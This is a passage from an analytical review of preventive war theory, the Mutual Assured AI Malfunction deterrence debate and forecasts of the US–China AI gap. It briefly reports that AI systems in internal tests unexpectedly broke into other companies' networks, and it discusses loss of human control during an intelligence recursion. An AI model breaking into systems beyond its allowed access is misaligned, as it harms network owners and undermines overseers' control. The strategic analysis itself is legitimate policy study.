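# Forecasts of a Rival's AI Lead and the Case for Preventive Sabotage or Attack

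## Why would a state attack a rival over AI that does not exist yet?

A preventive attack uses force to stop a rival from becoming stronger, even though the rival is not about to attack. Strategists have begun to ask whether advanced AI could tempt states, above all the United States and China, into such attacks. They are concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks. Superintelligence does not exist yet, and on most accounts neither does AGI. The first state to build such a system might gain a decisive lead, an advantage large enough to dominate its rivals militarily or politically. A rival that forecast this lead would have a reason to act before it arrived.

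### Prevention, preemption and sabotage

A state attacks preemptively out of a more immediate fear. It believes its rival is about to strike, and wants to strike first. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, compares the two states to gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff to enforce a truce, neither can trust one. He doubts that this logic alone has started many wars. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, that advantage became a concern only late in the crisis.

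Levy thinks preventive motives are more common, and he cites the historian A.J.P. Taylor, who held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, Levy argues that the strength of the motive depends on how fast a state expects to decline, how far behind it expects to end up, and how likely it thinks a later war is. Fears about AI are mostly preventive because they concern what a rival could demand once it had AI-designed weapons or an AI-driven economy, which may be years away.

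A state can also choose how much force to use. A missile strike on a data centre, one of the large computing sites where companies train and run AI, would be an open military attack, and the victim would soon know who had ordered it. Sabotage, for instance by cyberattack, may leave the victim unsure who was responsible. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller points out that covert attacks undermine deterrence by threat of punishment, since a state cannot credibly threaten to punish an attacker it may never identify. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrence regime, relies on preventive sabotage of this kind.

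### Why costly wars happen at all

War destroys things that both sides want. Rational leaders know this beforehand, so they should look for a settlement that gives each side what it could expect from fighting, without the losses. Fearon gives the example of two players who must agree how to divide $100. Either can go to war instead, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each player (half of $100, less $20), so any split that gives each more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting. Fearon proves that such a settlement exists whenever war causes losses, neither state likes gambling, and the stakes can be divided finely enough.

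It follows that a state's hope of gaining by war does not explain the war, even when the hope is well founded. Nor does the mere fact that a rival is growing. One has to show what kept the two sides from the deal that both would have preferred. He finds two answers that he thinks matter in practice. (A third, stakes that nobody can divide, he considers rare, because states can add side payments or link one dispute to another.)

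One answer is private information. A government knows things about its own forces and determination that its rival does not, and it has a motive to exaggerate both. If both players in the $100 game felt certain of victory, each would hold out for $80, and no split could satisfy them. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan understood how the fighting would go far better than Russia did, and it might have won concessions by sharing what it knew. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its army, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

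Governments can hide much about their AI capabilities. Delaney notes in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that outsiders can estimate a rival's data centres fairly well from satellite images, but have much more trouble learning what algorithms run inside them and how capable the resulting systems are. He expects this gap to widen once developers keep their best models in-house for longer.

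The other answer is the commitment problem. A rising state cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength, so a deal that both sides would prefer to war may fail. According to *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, both states would welcome a guarantee but know it would be worthless once the rising state became dominant. Fearon points out that this can happen even when the two states agree about who is stronger now and who will be later, and understand each other's motives perfectly. The declining state fights because it dreads the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it does not fear a future invasion.

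His example is Germany before 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, in part because a stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary. Russia might well have wanted to promise restraint to avoid an attack, but nobody could have enforced the promise, and once Russia had grown stronger its government would have been tempted by a bolder policy, whatever it had originally intended. This preventive motive made German leaders much more willing to risk war, though he does not claim that it caused the war by itself. They seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way.

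The difference between the two causes matters for forecasts because better information might avert a war that comes from private information. In the commitment problem, both sides already know that power is going to shift, and that knowledge creates the danger. Changing the shift itself can help. A rising state may have an incentive to give away or limit some of the sources of its new strength, as European powers did when they allowed one another compensating gains of territory. Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues lists technology sharing and transparency among the inducements that might play a similar role for AGI.

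### How large a shift is enough?

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found that preventive wars, preemptive wars and disputes over strategic territory are all failures of commitment that involve a large, fast shift in power. To avoid war, a state that is weak today and strong tomorrow has to promise its rival concessions over several periods, but by the later periods it will no longer want to make them. War follows when the shift from one period to the next exceeds the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the prize after each side has received as much as it could secure by fighting. Speed matters because a slower shift requires smaller concessions in any one period.

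In a simple model, two states divide a prize worth 1 unit in every period, forever. They discount the future, so a unit in the next period is worth d today, where d is less than 1, and the whole stream is worth V = 1/(1 − d). If the declining state fights now, it expects to win a share p of the prize and loses c in the fighting, so war is worth pV − c to it. If it waits one period, its share falls by D, and war would then be worth (p − D)V − c.

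The rising state wants to buy peace. In the present period it can offer at most everything, which is 1. From the next period on it is the stronger party and will concede no more than its rival could get by fighting, and if fighting is worth less than nothing to the rival, it will concede nothing. The declining state therefore attacks if

pV − c > 1 + d × max[0, (p − D)V − c]

where "max" picks the larger of the two numbers. This is Fearon's condition for preventive war seen from the declining state's side, with the floor at zero written out.

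If d = 0.9, p = 0.5 and c = 1, then V = 10 and war now is worth 5 − 1 = 4. If power did not shift, waiting would be worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, and peace would hold. A shift of D lowers the value of waiting by 9D, because nine tenths of the prize's value lies beyond the present period. Without a shift, waiting is better than war by only 0.6, so war becomes the better choice once D exceeds 0.6/9, or about 0.067. A state that expects its share to drop from 50 per cent to 43 per cent will therefore fight, even though its rival is offering it the entire prize for the present period.

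A higher cost of war makes little difference at first. The critical shift rises only to about 0.089 at c = 3 and to about 0.1 just below c = 4. Above c = 4 there is no critical shift, and even a total loss of power would not make it rational to attack. A state that waits gets at least 1 unit now, even if it gets nothing afterwards, while a war that costs more than 4 is worth less than 1.

This is why nuclear retaliation matters so much in the debate. A loss of 4 is two fifths of everything at stake, and most governments would lose more than that in a nuclear exchange. The relevant loss is what the rival can inflict at the moment of the attack, with the weapons it already has, regardless of how AI may later affect nuclear arsenals.

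This result, however, depends on valuing domination by a rival at zero, which treats it as the loss of the prize and nothing worse. Suppose instead that leaders value subjugation at −5, whether it comes through a lost war or through waiting, and that they expect a total loss of power. War now is then worth half of 10 plus half of −5, less the cost, or 2.5 − c. Waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −3.5, so they would attack at any cost below 6. Fearon's definition has the same implication. He measures the cost of war relative to the value of what a state might win or lose, so leaders who believe their country's survival is in question will act as though that cost were lower.

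The exact thresholds depend on who sets the terms of peace. In the example, the rising state sets them and keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. In Powell's version of preventive war, the declining state makes the offers and keeps the savings, and he measures war's damage as the fraction of the prize it destroys. For very patient states, the shift in power needed to cause war is then the fraction destroyed divided by the fraction that survives. A war that destroyed a tenth of the prize would require a shift of about 11 percentage points, and one that destroyed a fifth would require 25. If war destroyed half or more, no shift would be enough. In both versions, the prospect of a sufficiently destructive war deters even a state facing total decline.

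Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) raise a more basic objection in *The Armed Peace*, which is that the theory does not specify how fighting resolves the commitment problem. In the models above, a war settles the division of the prize permanently. An attack on an AI project might only delay it, since the victim would keep its researchers and much of what they had learned. An attack that delays the project by two years is worth much less than pV, and the commitment problem remains afterward. The models also take the shift as given, although a state can choose to cause one.

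### Would AI bring such a shift?

People who expect such an attack usually start with AI's effect on research. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* argues that if AI systems automated scientific and technical work, progress would speed up in every field, including military technology, and one state might come to outmatch all the others before they could respond. States keep many of their promises today, the essay argues, because they will have to deal with one another again and can punish cheating. A state far enough ahead could prevent the others from retaliating, so it would no longer have that reason to keep its word.

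Delaney names several routes to a decisive lead. The leading state might outgrow the rest of the world economically, or invent and deploy weapons that nobody else can match. It might also undermine its rivals' second-strike forces, the nuclear weapons meant to survive a first attack and retaliate. He puts the chance that a state which alone develops superintelligence would gain a decisive lead at more than 50 per cent. One reader, who reported having spent some time on the question, put it below 10 per cent. Neither estimate rests on a method that others could check, so the two are best read as a sign of how much informed people disagree. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumption of a decisive military advantage counts against racing, because if superintelligence does confer one, a race towards it raises the risk of war between great powers.

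The sceptics mostly start from the history of war. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, accepts that AGI would bring military advantages but argues that people overrate them. Armies facing a clever opponent make themselves unpredictable, so even a perfect strategist would lose a good part of the time. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on a gamble, and quicker French and British generals could have turned it into a disaster. A superior intelligence could have picked the best gamble available, but it would still have been a gamble. In Ukraine, each side has countered the other's drones with jamming and simple netting. Weisiger adds that a military built around AGI would have to replace its equipment constantly, so the speed of resupply would limit it. He also argues that the United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan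 and Iraq for reasons other than a shortage of military power.

Most of these examples come from wars in which both sides could adapt at a broadly similar pace. The argument for a decisive lead depends on automated research ending that parity, so the examples are weaker evidence against it than they first appear. The nuclear argument is harder to answer. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon doubts that AGI could deliver a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power. Nobody can rehearse such a strike in the real world, and the defender can use decoys, move its forces at random, cut critical systems off from outside networks and find other ways to deliver its weapons. Even a small failure could mean the loss of cities. On this view, a state with a survivable arsenal can still protect what it values most even if its rival wins the AI race. In terms of the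 condition, D has a limit that AI does not remove, and c stays very high for any open attack on a nuclear power.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge it unlikely, in absolute terms, that pressure for preventive war over AGI would lead to actual war. Contrary to the usual picture, they think a state that already has AGI is more likely to start a war to preserve its monopoly than a lagging state is to start one to prevent a monopoly.

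Their judgement concerns war and may not apply to sabotage. If a covert operation has few downsides for the state that carries it out, c is small, and in the example above a small c meant that a shift of a few percentage points was enough. A government could therefore accept the sceptics' whole case against a decisive lead, expect a rival to gain only a modest edge, and still find covert sabotage worthwhile. The risk that the victim will identify the attacker and retaliate would then be the remaining restraint.

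Even if sceptics are right, a state could still attack, because its leaders act on what they believe. The main theme of Mueller's chapter is that the fear that a rival is close to an AGI-enabled first strike could bring on a preventive attack, even if such a strike is a technical fantasy. Weisiger grants as much when he writes that military AI will be politically destabilising only if leaders accept exaggerated claims about its immediate effects. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence) distinguishes whether American superintelligence would disempower China from whether China believes it would. The paper expects China to track American progress closely, so the two answers should not differ much. But it also notes that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that large language models, the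 technology behind today's leading systems, will scale up to superintelligence. Two governments looking at the same data centres could therefore assign very different values to D.

The terms p, D and c in the condition for preventive war are all estimates, and D in particular is a forecast about technology that nobody has built. A more accurate forecast could make the state that relies on it either more or less likely to attack. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps sees the main danger in a long, uncertain period before AGI, when states may misjudge one another's capabilities and intentions. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race could be safer. Powell's reading of the 1930s suggests that greater certainty can also lead to war. For a long time the British government was unsure how much Hitler wanted, and it made concessions. After Germany occupied what remained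 of Czechoslovakia, Britain grew more confident that it faced an adversary it was unwilling to satisfy, and it went to war.

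## Would the threat of sabotage deter a rival?

A government deters a rival by convincing it that an action would do it more harm than good or is too unlikely to succeed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) believe the threat of sabotage could deter bids for superintelligence. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), every state would expect its rivals to answer a bid for AI dominance with escalating sabotage, so none should make one. Critics at RAND, IAPS and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) soon disputed most of that reasoning. Hendrycks and Khoja replied to them in September 2025 in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

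### Three claims and two conclusions

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, complained that they could not tell whether MAIM was a prediction or a recommendation. Delaney later separated the two in his IAPS paper on deterrence. He casts the United States as the leader in AI and China as the saboteur, though he thinks the same logic would hold with the roles reversed. Russia might have even more reason to attack, since it has little hope of competing in AI. He reduces the argument to three claims:

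1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. If China expects this, it will attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months.
3. If China does so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

The prediction is that Chinese sabotage, or the threat of it, will prevent the United States from developing superintelligence alone. The recommendation is that people should help bring this situation about, because the safest likely path is for both countries to advance slowly under a continuing threat of sabotage. One could accept the prediction and reject the recommendation. Delaney points out that the choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much the extra time would help researchers make AI safe, and how one values a future shared with China compared with one that the United States dominates.

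He puts the first claim at about 70 per cent and the other two at about 60 per cent each, which gives roughly 25 per cent for all three. (The second and third figures assume that the earlier claims hold, so he can multiply them even if the claims are related.) The first two figures imply a 42 per cent chance that China attacks and causes a serious delay. Subtracting the 25 per cent leaves about a 17 per cent chance that the sabotage works but the United States does not back down, which is the outcome most likely to end in war. These are one researcher's judgements, and they leave out deterrence by a threat that is never carried out, because his second claim holds only if attacks cause the delay.

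Evidence on the first claim has shifted somewhat. Mazarr wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that, by most accounts, Chinese experts did not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. In August 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that some Chinese officials had begun to talk privately about arms control for AI. Evan Medeiros, a former member of the US National Security Council staff, described Chinese awareness of a capability gap that may favour the United States. This concern still falls well short of an expectation that the gap will disempower China.

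The third claim looks weakest, although Delaney rates it no lower than the second. It requires the country with the most to gain from superintelligence to give it up after a foreign attack, when its leaders would be under pressure not to look weak. They could instead move the work somewhere safer and carry on.

### Is losing a project worse than giving it up?

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that even a credible threat of sabotage would deter a state, because a state that stopped its project in response would lose everything the saboteur was threatening to destroy. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they say that halting would carry "essentially the same costs" as being attacked.

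David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), thinks an attack might harm the racer even less, because sabotage is more likely to delay a project than to end it. Developers who discover that someone has tampered with a model can return to an earlier copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has taken part in, which he grants are a small sample, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both kept going at a slower pace.

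A short calculation shows how much depends on the difference between stopping and being stopped. Suppose that a state could continue with ordinary AI development and leave out the step its rival has forbidden, and call the value of that course 0. Let G be what the state gains if it takes the step and succeeds, q the chance that sabotage defeats the attempt, and S what the state then loses compared with having obeyed. Racing pays if

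(1 − q)G > qS

If obeying the threat would leave the rival as badly off as being attacked, S is zero, and the rival is better off racing unless sabotage is certain to work. If S is positive, the threat can deter, but S may have to be very large. It must exceed a quarter of G if sabotage works four times in five, and all of G if sabotage works half the time. If G is lasting dominance over every other country, few losses of hardware would come close to that. Abecassis therefore expects a state that relies on MAIM to end up threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI. Strategists call this deterrence by punishment, whereas deterrence by denial works by convincing a rival that it will fail. He considers punishment much more likely to escalate.

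Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states should tie the threat to especially dangerous activities, above all an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. A rival could then give up the recursion and keep the rest of its AI industry, rather than go ahead and risk losing some of that industry to an attack. They add that a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protecting its project even if no attack came, which would slow it down. If it hardened its sites and refused to negotiate, other states would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerence.

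The narrower threat is a good answer to the RAND critics because it makes S greater than zero. It is a weaker answer to Abecassis. If recursion is the most plausible route to dominance, as Hendrycks and Khoja believe, a state that gives it up also gives up most of G, and the chance of defeating the project remains doubtful. Hendrycks and Khoja's claim about hardening is less convincing, because a government that wanted only to protect its companies from sabotage would also harden their data centres. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, even recommend a more resilient AI industry as a way to prevent conflict.

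The calculation also assumes that the other side restrains its own AI development. If a state thinks its rival is racing in secret, complying with the threat may lead to its own subjugation, so racing becomes more attractive at any value of q. Delaney expects that a China worried enough to attack would also accept limits on its own development in return for American restraint. The United States would have to be able to verify that China was keeping to those limits.

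More accurate forecasts of the lead would not remove this objection and might strengthen it. Both governments would know how large G is, and a large G gives the racer more reason to accept the risk. A better estimate of q might deter the racer if it showed that sabotage nearly always works, but q depends on defences and weapons that each side hides.

### Can a threat work without a clear red line?

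Wildeford and Delaney see no trigger in AI development as unmistakable as a missile launch is in nuclear deterrence. If the United States approaches superintelligence through many modest improvements, China has no obvious point at which to act, and the Americans can keep each step too small to justify a crisis, a tactic strategists call salami slicing.

Abecassis sets three conditions for a usable red line. A state must have to cross the line to do the dangerous thing, and its rivals must be able to detect the crossing and explain beforehand where the line is. He finds all three hard to meet for AI. A model that a company trains to write software will probably also be better at AI research, so a line around research ability would cover much ordinary commercial work. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. They can also make a model considerably more capable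 after its main training, by training it further or giving it better tools, so the results of an inspection may soon be out of date.

Abecassis also finds the original proposal circular. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that a state could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. But the state needs those inspections to tell whether its rival has crossed the line that would trigger sabotage, and until it can tell, the threat isn't credible. Abecassis suggests that the state could avoid this problem by threatening other assets until the rival admits inspectors, but that amounts to blackmail, which governments have good reason to resist.

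Hendrycks and Khoja answer that recursion is a specific red line. They think disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AI systems were designing the next generation without human help. They also deny that deterrence needs exact lines. American generals have indicated that the country might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure. They have never said how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival seems willing to test the limit. Courts likewise enforce laws that require people to act "reasonably". In a similar example from Delaney, Russia does not know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it is still more cautious than it would otherwise be. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would be useless.

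In these examples, the event is easy to detect, even though the response is uncertain. A power grid failure is obvious, and radar operators can follow an aircraft. But a recursion might begin inside a company whose AI systems already do much of the research, with the human share shrinking each month. China would have to guess whether it had begun. The company could also keep a few people nominally in charge and deny that its research was fully autonomous.

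Ambiguity creates a second difficulty, because a threat deters only if the rival believes that complying will keep it safe. A government that does not know what would trigger sabotage cannot be sure that stopping short of recursion will protect its data centres, so it has less reason to stop. Vague threats may make a rival cautious about the most blatant steps, but they are unlikely to keep its AI development at any particular level.

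Better forecasting would help more here than it does with weak punishment. If both governments could tell which activities would produce a decisive lead, they could draw the line safely short of those activities. But they would have to share the forecast. If China alone knew which kind of training run was dangerous, it would have a more precise threshold for acting, and the United States could cross it without knowing.

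### How much time would there be?

Even a state that recognised a recursion at once might be unable to stop it. Abecassis observes that a state that waits until a rival has deployed such systems has waited as long as it possibly could, and that some people find it plausible that a recursion would go too quickly for others to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja take him to mean days to weeks, though he does not give that figure. They reply that most projections allow months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, and that if this proves wrong, the same inspections could support earlier red lines.

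A saboteur may have to act well before a rival reaches superintelligence, so months to years may not be enough time. In Mazarr's summary of the RAND critique, any side that gets far enough ahead before it is hit can prevent the attack, and so has a veto over its rival's strategy. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) write that other countries must detect and respond to a secret advance within the "breakout time", which is how long a country needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. If detection takes two months, a decision another two and the operation one, the breakout time must be at least five months. Barnett and Scher, who both work at MIRI, warn that governments are slow and may not have prepared methods of sabotage.

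They also expect breakout times to shrink. Once AI systems that can automate AI research exist, a country might break out quickly even with limited computing power. Making breakout slower again could require deleting those systems and going back to weaker ones, and a rival would find it very hard to confirm that no copy remained.

This objection is in tension with the one about red lines. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no single moment allows one country to impose its will. Rivals would then have time to respond but no clear threshold for doing so, whereas a sudden leap would create an obvious threshold but leave little time to act. MAIM works best between these extremes. Delaney thinks a transition of months to years would probably let China notice and respond. He adds that if progress were much slower, the United States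 might never gain a decisive lead.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that the fear would exist without MAIM, but a government that has publicly promised to act against a recursion will find it harder to wait when its evidence is poor, because waiting would make its next threat less credible. Whether MAIM adds to the danger therefore depends on whether governments have arranged inspections, and agreed how to respond to a suspected recursion, before the first serious alarm.

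A forecast could remove the problem of time if it came early enough for governments to negotiate, but it could also make the problem worse. If a government learned from an accurate forecast that a recursion would take only a few weeks, it would have to act before one began, based on signs of preparation, which are easier to misread.

### Keeping out thieves but not spies

The scheme depends on an unusual level of security. Barnett and Scher point out that AI projects must be secure enough to stop terrorists and other non-state groups from stealing their models, but not so secure that rival states cannot see their progress and sabotage them. Weaker security lets dangerous AI spread to groups that nobody can deter. A state whose rival has stronger security cannot tell when that rival has crossed a red line or do much about it.

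Such a middle level may exist, because a large intelligence service has more money, patience and well-placed people than a criminal group has. But it would be hard to maintain, because a developer cannot leave a weakness open to China alone, and a state that steals a model may fail to guard its own copy. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang themselves expect AI to produce capable hackers that rogue groups could use, which would narrow the skill gap the arrangement relies on.

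Each act of sabotage also tends to make the next one harder. Barnett and Scher ask whether states could keep doing it, since each side would strengthen its defences and eventually no method might work. Hendrycks and Khoja considered security at most laboratories remarkably lax in September 2025, so states could probably get in then. But they were describing conditions at the time, and a company that suffered an attack would want to improve its security. For those who favour MAIM, Delaney lists policies that would deliberately preserve this weakness, such as not pursuing the highest level of cybersecurity. He also lists building data centres in remote places, so that attacks would kill fewer people. A government that adopted such policies would be asking its companies to leave their most valuable property within reach of foreign intelligence services.

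Wildeford and Delaney argue that China might stay competitive by stealing American models, which would give it less need to sabotage them. In his later paper, Delaney adds that China's shortage of computing power might keep it behind even with the same models.

Governments could not learn how to maintain this balance from more accurate forecasts, and those forecasts may depend on the same security weakness that makes sabotage possible. A spy who can read a laboratory's test results can forecast its progress, and may have got in by a route that a saboteur could also use. The government with the best forecast of a rival's lead is therefore likely to be well placed to attack that rival. When the laboratory fixes the weakness, the spying government loses both its forecast and its means of sabotage.

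### Who did it, and who strikes back?

Nuclear powers can tell where a missile came from, and they expect enough of their own weapons to survive for a devastating reply. Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAIM meets neither condition. They say that AI could imitate another country's coding style and communication patterns, so the victim would not know whom to punish, and that it is unclear whether the victim could retaliate effectively. In a comment below their essay, a defender of MAIM objected that the proposal concerns attacks on AI projects, not attacks by AI, and that a victim could easily trace a missile strike.

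Hendrycks and Khoja think the comparison with nuclear retaliation is mistaken. States would sabotage a project because it threatened them, whether or not anyone had attacked first, so no weapon has to survive a first strike. They also argue that deterrence does not depend on attribution, because a developer who expects sabotage has a reason to hold back, whoever might carry it out.

They are right about the developer's expectations, but they also want sabotage to send a message. They write that when all other communication has failed, a rival learns from early escalations that it has crossed a line. A rival whose training run fails for unknown reasons doesn't learn this, because it may suspect a bug, a disgruntled employee or a different country. To send the message, the saboteur has to let the victim know who acted and why, which makes the saboteur a target for retaliation.

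The threat to sabotage must also be credible, and a rival can try to deter the saboteur by threatening to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, in which the first Trump administration said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same American position to show that ambiguous threats work. If that threat is strong enough to protect the power grid, it may also protect American data centres, at least against the more destructive attacks. China might then risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. Mazarr adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

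How far the objection holds depends on the kind of attack. Quiet sabotage carries little risk for the attacker and may be worth repeating, but it sends no clear warning and probably only causes delay. A strike that the victim can trace would send one, but few governments would dare to order it. Neither kind of attack makes MAIM as reliable as its proponents want, and knowing more about the rival's lead would not change this. A forecast of AI progress does not identify a saboteur, and it may even encourage a wrong accusation, because a victim who knows that its rival expected to fall behind will suspect that rival first.

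### Would a state mistake an accident for sabotage?

*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), an article for The Intercept, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that their software unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during internal tests. If such a system got into a Chinese AI laboratory and damaged a training run, investigators might trace the intrusion to an American company. The company would say that it was an accident, but the Chinese government would know that an American saboteur would say the same.

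The near miss in Biddle's title comes from a CNN report of September 2026. That spring, CNN reported, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model to produce an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. The incident supports a worry about false alarms, since officers nearly acted against a nuclear power because of that error, but no government mistook a stray AI system for a foreign attack.

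The mistake is still plausible, especially if the victim already expects sabotage. Suppose investigators judge the evidence to be three times as likely after an accident as after a deliberate attack. A government that had put the chance of sabotage at 10 per cent before seeing the evidence should lower it to about 4 per cent. One that had put it at 60 per cent, because it believed its rival feared an imminent American lead, should lower it only to 33 per cent, and might still order a reprisal if the stakes seem high. MAIM is designed to raise these initial suspicions, because it deters by making everyone expect sabotage.

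The companies disclosed the known incidents, which is reassuring because prompt disclosure gives other governments something to check. Disclosure would help less in a crisis, when leaders trust little of what they see. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads the command where the mistaken ship report originated, warned in August 2026 that adversaries' use of simple AI tools was weakening leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026). A victim might doubt genuine logs that cleared its rival, or believe forged logs that incriminated the rival.

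Even an accurate forecast of the lead can worsen this problem. If China correctly expects to fall behind within a year, and the United States knows it, American officials will see that China had a motive to cause any unexplained failure.

### Is sabotage aggression or self-defence?

Hendrycks and Khoja say the RAND critics called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". They reply that the description better fits a state racing for total dominance, because that state threatens everyone else's survival and a state that disrupts the attempt is defending itself. They grant that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation. But they expect norms to change as officials understand the danger, and they note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

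The dispute affects whether deterrence works, because a victim that regards the attack as aggression is more likely to strike back. Current norms favour the state racing to build AI. Wildeford and Delaney point out that most people see training AI as normal and firing missiles at data centres as unacceptable. Cyberattacks are more familiar, and Delaney considers them already normal between states.

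Hendrycks and Khoja describe sabotage as preemption and compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. By the usual distinction it is prevention, because the racer is not about to attack anyone and may never do so. Governments have often called preventive attacks self-defence, and any state could use a rule that allowed them. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion. If pursuing one can count as an act of war, China and the United States could each already claim a right to act against the other's companies, even though each would see its own project as a precaution against its rival's.

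Their case is stronger when the danger is that developers will lose control of the AI. Hendrycks and Khoja note that during a recursion, with little human oversight, even the racer's allies would have reason to be alarmed. Other countries could then object without having to guess what the racer's government intended to do with its lead. The racer would also be in danger, so its leaders would have a reason to stop that they could present at home as prudence rather than surrender.

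A more accurate forecast could help outsiders judge whether a claim of self-defence was genuine, provided they could check the forecast. More governments might accept an attempt to disrupt a project if independent experts agreed that it was months from giving its owner the power to disarm its rivals. A saboteur would have a much weaker excuse if the experts expected only a modest lead. But a forecast of capability could not show how the owner would use its power, and Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any rival would accept assurances about that.

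## How accurately can a rival's lead be forecast?

A government considering sabotage needs to estimate four things: when a rival will reach some dangerous capability, how far ahead the rival will then be, whether that lead would be decisive, and how late an attack could still stop it. People debating sabotage often conflate these estimates, but an analyst can be right about one and badly wrong about the rest. For example, two forecasters might agree that China is eight months behind and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

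The evidence is strongest on the current gap between published American and Chinese models, which several organisations measure and others can check. Forecasts of when a capability will arrive depend on extrapolation and expert judgement. There is almost no evidence on whether a lead would be decisive or how much time an attacker would have, because nobody has held such a lead or started an intelligence recursion.

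### When will the capability arrive?

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by estimating how long each would take a skilled person. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR found that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months.

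The difference grows with extrapolation. Going from tasks of 16 hours to tasks of a working month, or about 167 hours, takes roughly 3.4 doublings, which is about 10 months at METR's rate and 15 months at the other group's slowest rate. The starting point is also uncertain. In May 2026 METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. The measure therefore becomes unreliable at about the level where a government worried about automated research would most want to use it.

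The pace of progress can also change. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as it had over the previous two, with the change in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40 per cent later that year. An analyst who had extended the old trend in Epoch AI's index would have expected two years of progress at the new pace to take nearly four. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But two steady years are weak evidence of how fast progress will be once AI systems do most of the research.

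Forecasts based on judgement disagree by decades, in part because they concern different events. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in June 2026 that its median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. Its demanding definition requires AI to outdo a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In July 2026, the estimates on the forecasting site Metaculus were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a roughly 60 per cent chance that an AI system will build its successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

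Clark has an interest in his company's prospects, but the event he describes is the closest of these to an intelligence recursion, which a saboteur would want to prevent. AI might start to design its successors long before it could replace the best professionals in every office job, so the 2050 estimate is less reassuring than it looks. That estimate may also be too late even for replacing those professionals, since the Forecasting Research Institute concluded in 2026 that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Passing a test is easier than mastering an occupation, however, so these results do not settle the date of AGI. An error of a year in either direction would be a good result for any of these forecasts.

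### How far behind is China?

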